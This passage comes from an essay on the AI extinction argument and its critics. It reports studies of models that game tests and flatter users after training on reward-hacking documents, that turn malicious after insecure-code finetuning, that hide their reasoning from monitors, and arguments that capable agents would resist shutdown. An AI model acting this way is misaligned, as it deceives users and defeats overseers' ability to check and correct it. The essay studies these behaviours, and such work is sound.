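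These results don't show that he was right about the outcome. The blackmail test was contrived, and none of the models pursued one strange goal as consistently as his mannequin-maker. *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), suggests that good conduct may be easier to instil than he thinks, but also easier to lose. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. In about a fifth of its answers to a chosen set of questions, the model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The training had apparently changed its behaviour as a whole. If a model has something like a general idea of good behaviour, developers may not have to instil each human value separately, but a small mistake could also damage many values together.

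The evidence from good behaviour may also be getting weaker, because good behaviour gives people better grounds for trust when they can follow a model's reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their visible reasoning reveals when asked to.

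### Forecasts that drew money and talent into AI

A prediction can help cause what it predicts. The standard example is a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies this idea to AI and argues that the worst disruption may come from both the technology and how society reacts to expecting a Singularity.

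In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky wanted "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" and hoped to persuade internet tycoons, programmers and the readers of *Wired*. Something like this happened within about fifteen years. DeepMind's founders met their first large investor through the Singularity Summit, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book in the year he helped to found OpenAI. Many of the founders had also accepted the prediction that a rival would build advanced AI if they didn't.

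The predictions clearly influenced these people, but probably did less to speed up AI's development. Early funding was tiny compared with what companies spent after ChatGPT proved popular, and by then commercial motives were enough to sustain the spending. The forecasts probably had more influence on who led the field and how early competition began than on whether anyone would build large language models.

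Predictions of disaster can work the same way. In a preface to the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky passed on a reminder from the researcher Andrew Critch that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it is impossible will not try. Yudkowsky added that some leading researchers would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world.

But predictions can also make the outcomes they describe less likely. Jedlička criticises scenarios in which society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, since people who expect a disaster often organise to prevent it. The employees and company heads who called for slower AI development in 2026 had been reading such forecasts for years, so the warnings may help to slow the race they helped to start.

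### Training text about dangerous AI

Forecasts may also affect AI more directly. Language models learn from text, and a good deal of it now describes AIs that deceive people and seize power. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI, the model might use those descriptions to predict how an AI behaves.

Researchers at Anthropic tested a version of this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu and colleagues, 2025). They wrote two sets of artificial documents about "reward hacking", or getting a high score by cheating. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to it, and the other described Claude as avoiding it. Neither included examples of how to cheat. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to flatter users and sometimes tampered with the tests for their own code. Further training with methods companies normally use removed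 the most serious behaviour.

Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) went further in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AIs behaving badly or well. The models had 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by present standards. Those trained on more text about bad AIs chose harmful actions more often in test questions, while more text about good AIs lowered the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

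Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it were in a published experiment on deceptive AI. Transcripts of the experiment had accidentally ended up in its training data.

Descriptions of AI therefore influence how models behave, at least in small models and under some conditions. This does not mean that people should have kept quiet about the dangers. Tice and colleagues used text produced for their study, so nobody knows how much of a commercial model's behaviour comes from Yudkowsky's essays, from films and novels, or from reports of real failures. Developers can also filter their data or add better examples, which is far easier than persuading people everywhere to stop writing about dangerous machines.

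The experiments also matter to the extinction argument. If models misbehave mostly because they imitate stories, the problem may be fairly easy to correct. But according to Omohundro and Bostrom, a capable agent would have reason to resist shutdown even if nobody had written about such an agent, and better training text would not remove that reason.

### Public fear of extinction

Fear of extinction has spread far beyond readers of such essays. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared this poll with four others in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found more negative than positive views in all five. In an AP-NORC poll published that October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent thought development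 was too fast and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

People can be "somewhat concerned" about a danger they think is very unlikely, so the first figure does not mean that three in four Americans expect to die because of AI. The polls also do not show where the fear came from. Someone may have picked it up from a film, Hinton's interviews, the heads of AI companies or losing work to a chatbot, and may never have heard of the Extropians.

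## Whether the argument's origins count against it

Many people who now fear extinction by AI have never heard of the Extropians, but several critics of the extinction argument treat its origins as a reason to doubt it. They describe the argument as apocalyptic religion in secular form, as a descendant of eugenics, or as a story that suits the companies building AI. Any of these descriptions could be historically accurate without giving anyone a reason to change their mind about the argument's premises.

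### Apocalyptic religion in secular form

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He identified three main elements in the religious texts: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies for living in it. He found the same elements in the AI books. Their writers resent the limits of the body and look forward to a virtual world, where they expect people to live as minds inside machines and to be immortal because those minds can be copied.

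This fits Moravec and Kurzweil closely but the extinction argument much less well, because people who expect a superintelligence to kill everybody do not expect a heavenly world to follow or a group of believers to be spared.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Émile Torres calls transhumanism a "secular religion" that promises eternal life and a kind of resurrection through cryonics, and whose followers don't believe in God but propose to build one. In this reading, an AI that turns on its makers is the demon. The early texts support the reading to some extent, since Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* allowed for both endless growth and extermination.

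James Hughes takes the comparison further, and he is a transhumanist himself. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, argues that Enlightenment thinkers took over the religious hope for a perfected body and society and looked to science to fulfil it. He finds two more specific parallels among singularitarians:

- **An elect.** Moravec wrote in *Robot* that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this might happen to humans who stay too long on Earth. Hughes reads this as damnation for late adopters and paradise for the chosen.
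- **Inevitability.** Most religious millennialists believe that sacred history will run its course whatever people do. Hughes thinks most singularitarians see technology the same way, and dismiss wars, bans and energy crises as unlikely to stop it.

He called Yudkowsky's institute the "messianic" branch of the movement. In his view, its plan to protect humanity by building a benevolent god was "magical thinking".

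Yudkowsky had tried to rule out such readings in advance. His principle of "Ultratechnology" required singularitarians to treat the Singularity as something people cause by ordinary technical means, such as pressing a button, and not by magic, such as chanting a spell. Anyone who privately expected the Singularity to set off Armageddon was to use a separate word for each event and keep the belief out of the engineering.

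The rule covers how the event is supposed to happen, but not why people find it believable. Geraci and Hughes argue that an old hope can make people receptive to a forecast, even if the forecast mentions only machines. Hughes's 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association has the same limitation as a defence. More than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human effort rather than divine intervention, but followers of a secular religion would give the same answer.

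In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan sees nothing sinister in the resemblance, since atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. This is a fair defence of the movement's character, but people who draw meaning from a belief may still be slow to notice evidence against it.

Thelot compares the AI scenario to a list of dates on which people expected the world to end. Those failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, but they are weaker evidence against extinction in general, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Nuclear war also resembles a prophesied apocalypse, with fire from the sky and a few survivors in shelters, but the warheads exist. Unlike a prophet, a nuclear strategist can explain how the disaster would happen in a way that outsiders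 can check.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The most influential attack on the argument's origins came in 2024 from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, and Torres, a former longtermist. They argued that so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence because of seven movements, which they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. "Cosmism" here mainly means Ben Goertzel's programme of merging with machines and re-engineering the universe, and "Rationalism" means the community around LessWrong.

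According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue from this evidence that the movements share people, values and ancestors.

The strongest evidence concerns the people involved. Torres calls anyone linked to more than one of the movements a "TESCREAList", and names Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Altman among others. Bostrom, the clearest case, took part in the Extropians' mailing list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped to found longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres added that Bostrom's institute had shared offices for many years with the main effective altruist organisation.

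Torres describes the shared values as a vision in which technology ends scarcity and death and fills space with posthumans. Gebru identifies another shared feature, the utilitarian habit of trying to maximise some total.

The claim about ancestry starts with two waves of eugenics. The first tried to change whole populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. The second relies on genetic engineering and similar technologies, which might alter a person within one generation. Gebru and Torres connect the two through transhumanism, which first-wave eugenicists helped to develop. Julian Huxley, who wrote "Transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that the old racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in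 the movement to build general AI.

Torres supports this by quoting Bostrom. In his paper on existential risks, Bostrom considered the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children, until humanity became "a less brainy but more fertile species". He had also once written to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom later apologized and repudiated the message, but Torres objects that the apology did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence.

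*Whose Safety?* (November 2026) still relies on the thesis to argue that the future these movements imagine for "all of humanity" does not include Black people. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2023), which describes the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers without taking a side, reports that some ethicists think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research. Moral and intellectual legitimacy are different, however. Racism in a research community is a reason to change who runs it and whose interests it considers, whether or not its technical claims are correct.

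Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on where the idea of AI-caused extinction came from. Engineers make a product safe by deciding what it is for and testing it for that use. Nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, but they worry about a different failure.

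### Disagreement inside the bundle

Brennan mainly objects that the acronym groups together people who disagree. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone. Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy. Hughes's surveys show similar divisions within transhumanism. Left-wing members of the World Transhumanist Association outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one, and only a minority of transhumanists expected a Singularity by 2050.

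But Brennan also concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can quarrel only because they both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will largely determine it, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look to a medieval peasant like two factions of the same creed. Torres could accept all of this, since a worldview consists largely of what its members don't think to argue about. For example, nobody on the Extropians' list was likely to object that posthumans were a bad idea.

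The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* complains that a critic can discredit anything by grouping it arbitrarily with bad things. The warning is sound, but the TESCREAL grouping is not arbitrary, because the same people, donors and texts recur throughout it.

The more serious problem is that the bundle includes people who disagree about whether AI is likely to cause extinction. Torres says that its "doomers" and "accelerationists" want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone, which is the question the extinction argument tries to answer. If the same background produces both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, it cannot be the reason Yudkowsky expects extinction.

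This history may be more useful for explaining why people build AI. In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres writes that the race to general AI emerged to fulfil a "cosmic mission". The histories of DeepMind and OpenAI partly support this, although Torres has acknowledged that Google and Microsoft want to make money.

### What the eugenic ancestry implies

Transhumanists reply that they reject old-style eugenics. According to Hughes, almost all of them are "adamantly libertarian" about reproduction. They consider selective breeding a foolish distraction from gene therapies that could make desirable traits available to everyone.

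This answers the charge that they want to coerce people, but not two other charges. Torres argues that even a "liberal" eugenics, which relies on parents' choices, would restrict freedom in practice. Hughes himself provides some evidence for this when he reports that some sympathetic bioethicists believe people have a moral obligation to adopt enhancements. Such a belief could put heavy pressure on parents even without a law. People who reject force can also still rank others by intelligence, and that ranking is what offends Torres in Bostrom's remarks about fertility.

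The eugenic history bears on the extinction argument only through the idea of intelligence. Premise 1 seems to assume a single scale with people partway up and superintelligence far above them. Eugenicists promoted such a scale to rank human beings, so if it measures people badly, the premise might be flawed too. But the premise doesn't need a single scale, because a machine that surpassed people at research, engineering, strategy and persuasion would be dangerous even if these were unrelated skills. Someone who thinks IQ is worthless can still ask whether machines are acquiring these skills. The history matters more to the future that transhumanists hope for, in which somebody has to decide which traits count as improvements.

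### The interests of those building AI

The writer Adam Becker argues that people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as those who promise it will solve every problem. According to Religion News Service, he thinks many such predictions come from "grifters", but that even sincere ones feed the enthusiasm they are meant to challenge.

Critics have suggested several ways this could work. A product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Gebru and Torres think that talk of extinction lets companies call themselves safety organisations while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes such fears as "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems, and argues that they help to justify leaving control of the technology to a few people.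 The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence for the charge, since people who feared the technology concluded that they should build it, which was convenient for them.

Self-interest doesn't easily explain why people believe the argument, because Good, Vinge and Bostrom all wrote about extinction before there was an AI company that could profit from it. Some recent warnings have also gone against the interests of the people making them. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, in a post quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that executives choose sensible-sounding language for the press and express their fear in private. If the warnings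 were advertising, the executives should sound more frightened in public than in private.

The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's concern and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. At about the same time, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety questions, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on an opinion poll.

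None of this is conclusive. Coxon is only one witness, Hubinger's job exists because of the danger he describes, and a company may have several reasons to delay a share sale. Still, sincere belief is the simplest explanation for giving up a job at one of these companies.

Sincerity does not refute Becker's charge, though. Interests can determine which sincere people get money and attention, so they may explain why the argument is so prominent even if they do not explain why anyone accepts it. Interests can also favour dismissing the danger, since this helps companies that want to avoid regulation. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a hostile survey of sceptics' arguments, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) decline to judge whether any sceptic has a hidden motive. They also deny that safety research could be a scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off if the problem turned out to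 be easy and the researchers all lost their jobs. But that does not rule out a financial motive, because researchers may not welcome a finding that would cost them their salaries.

### When a belief's origins are evidence

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé recalled that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but later experiments confirmed the structure.

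A belief's origins can also matter by showing that people's acceptance of it is no evidence either way about whether it is true. To show this, a sound debunking argument has to establish that people would have held the belief whether or not it was true. Their acceptance is then like the reading on a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, which is no evidence of the room's temperature, even though the room may happen to be at 20 degrees.

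Probability theory makes the test precise. When someone learns that a group believes a claim, the odds of the claim change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the belief if the claim is true ÷ chance of the belief if it is false)

If the group would have believed the claim whether or not it was true, its belief does not change the claim's odds. Debunking can therefore cancel the weight of the group's opinion, but it cannot make the claim less likely than it was before anyone consulted the group. If the group's argument has steps that outsiders can check, they can still do so without trusting the group.

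The test applies to critics as well. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, argues that Gebru and Torres's claims about millenarianism echo theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if that is right, their criticisms may still be correct.

### The test applied to each premise

The argument's origins count somewhat against the early versions of premise 1. People who longed for the Singularity had a motive to expect it whether or not it was coming, and the groups closest to transhumanism did predict earlier dates than other researchers, so their confidence in the 1990s was weak evidence. As of 2026, the case for expecting highly capable machines rests on what machines can already do, which anyone can test. The claim that AI will go quickly from human ability to far beyond it has much less independent support, so its supporters'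 motives still matter.

The singularitarians' hopes cannot explain why they accepted premise 2, because they wanted superintelligence to be good. Yudkowsky defended the belief that it would be good for years before giving it up. After he changed his mind, however, his institute existed to solve the problem, which gave it some reason to keep finding the problem difficult. A critic can use this incentive to question the view that doom is nearly certain, which is most common among people close to the institute. The incentive does not affect the weaker claim that people may fail to give a machine the aims they intended, which Norbert Wiener had already made in 1960.

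For premise 3, the most plausible debunking explanation is that people are wary of powerful strangers, and would probably fear a cleverer machine even if it were harmless. This fear has nothing to do with transhumanism, and Butler and Čapek were appealing to it long before the Extropians. This fear is a reason to distrust the gut feeling that superior machines would kill people, but not the argument from instrumental convergence, parts of which Turner and Gallow have checked mathematically.

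Transhumanists were unusually likely to doubt premise 4, that humanity's replacement would be a loss. Moravec rejected it, and the young Yudkowsky was prepared to give it up, so the argument's transhumanist origins are no reason to be suspicious of this premise. A successionist could instead argue that people believe it because evolution would make any species dread its own end, whether or not that end was bad. But evolution would also have made people hate pain and love their children, whether or not pain was bad or children mattered. Anyone who rejects premise 4 on these grounds must also reject most other moral beliefs, probably including the belief that better minds ought to inherit the world.

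Debunking works best against the largest versions of premise 5, because someone who already hopes for a posthuman civilisation will regard its loss as enormous. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) complains that Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two leading longtermists, do not mention that the views behind longtermism had circulated in Silicon Valley decades earlier. She traces the first version to Bostrom, whom she calls their mentor, and to the Extropians' list. The omission does not make longtermism false, and Parfit, Schell and Sagan had reached a more modest version of premise 5 by thinking about nuclear war. But a reader unaware of the connection may count Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill as three independent authorities.

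### Ten endorsers or one

Endorsements from several authorities can be much stronger evidence if the authorities reached their conclusions separately than if they influenced one another. Suppose that someone gives a claim odds of 1 to 1,000, and that each independent endorsement by a competent person triples those odds. Ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, which raises them to about 59 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If nine of the ten people copied the tenth, the odds only triple, and the probability is 0.3 per cent. If the ten belong to three groups that each reached the conclusion separately, the odds are multiplied by 27, and the probability is 2.6 per cent.

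People who accept an argument after studying it are not just copying, because they might have found a mistake. But then the people who studied it and rejected it count too. Suppose that 60 per cent of careful readers would accept the argument if it were sound, and 20 per cent if it were not. Each reader who accepts it triples the odds (60 ÷ 20), and each who rejects it halves them (40 ÷ 80). If four out of ten accept it, the combined factor is

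3^4 ÷ 2^6 = 81 ÷ 64, or about 1.3.

The odds that the argument is right have risen by almost nothing. But if the six people who rejected it lose interest and leave the forum, a newcomer will meet only the four who accepted it and may conclude that the odds have risen 81-fold.

This kind of selection shows up in surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard almost the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers in 2023. Before the event began, the typical audience member put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50 per cent, while the researchers' median was 5 per cent. People who attend an event about extinction are already unusual, but the gap may also reflect the slightly different wording and the great improvement in AI between the two surveys.

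*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question researchers had been asked. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which include the arguments and probably the earlier surveys. Their answers may therefore carry little more weight than a handful of independent opinions.

Public opinion is not fully independent either. In the poll that Kommersant describes, 63 per cent of 2,100 Americans thought there was a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17 per cent thought it almost certain. The pollsters surveyed them between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation had been in the news.

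### What AI researchers think

A survey of a whole field is better evidence, because it includes people who have never visited the forums. But the surveyors have often had links to the old communities. Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, when both worked at the institute Bostrom had founded.

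The survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 is still the largest on extinction. The 1,321 researchers who answered its most general question gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, which is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Serious concern had therefore spread well beyond the transhumanists' successors by 2023. But the typical researcher thought extinction unlikely, which is very different from the view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

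Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part in the survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions adopted an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the survey used four different wordings, and that the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the fourth. This shows that the exact wording made little difference, but it does not fully answer Dietterich, because all four versions asked about extinction or something comparable.

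The low response rate is also a problem. The team invited about 20,000 researchers, including Dietterich, and 2,778 replied, or roughly 14 per cent. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the true median is lower.

Researchers give a very different impression when they answer in their own words. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a post on a small website, describes a University College London survey that asked open-ended questions. Respondents mentioned misinformation, job losses and surveillance far more often than extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may well mention a likelier problem first, and someone who does not mention extinction may still think it possible.

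The most recent survey, by the news site Cybernews, questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results. Of the respondents, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad. Most thought the greatest dangers lay in how people would use AI and in its effects on society. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be wrong by nine or ten percentage points, and a "major risk" need not mean extinction. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026),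 apparently about the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI.

Individual researchers at the leading companies have given much higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. These figures cover different periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. As with forecast dates, the people who give estimates publicly may also be unrepresentative.

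Forecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, although superforecasters had earlier doubted that general AI would arrive in the next few decades. A system far short of superintelligence could cause an event of that size, so people can expect one without accepting any of the extinction argument's premises.
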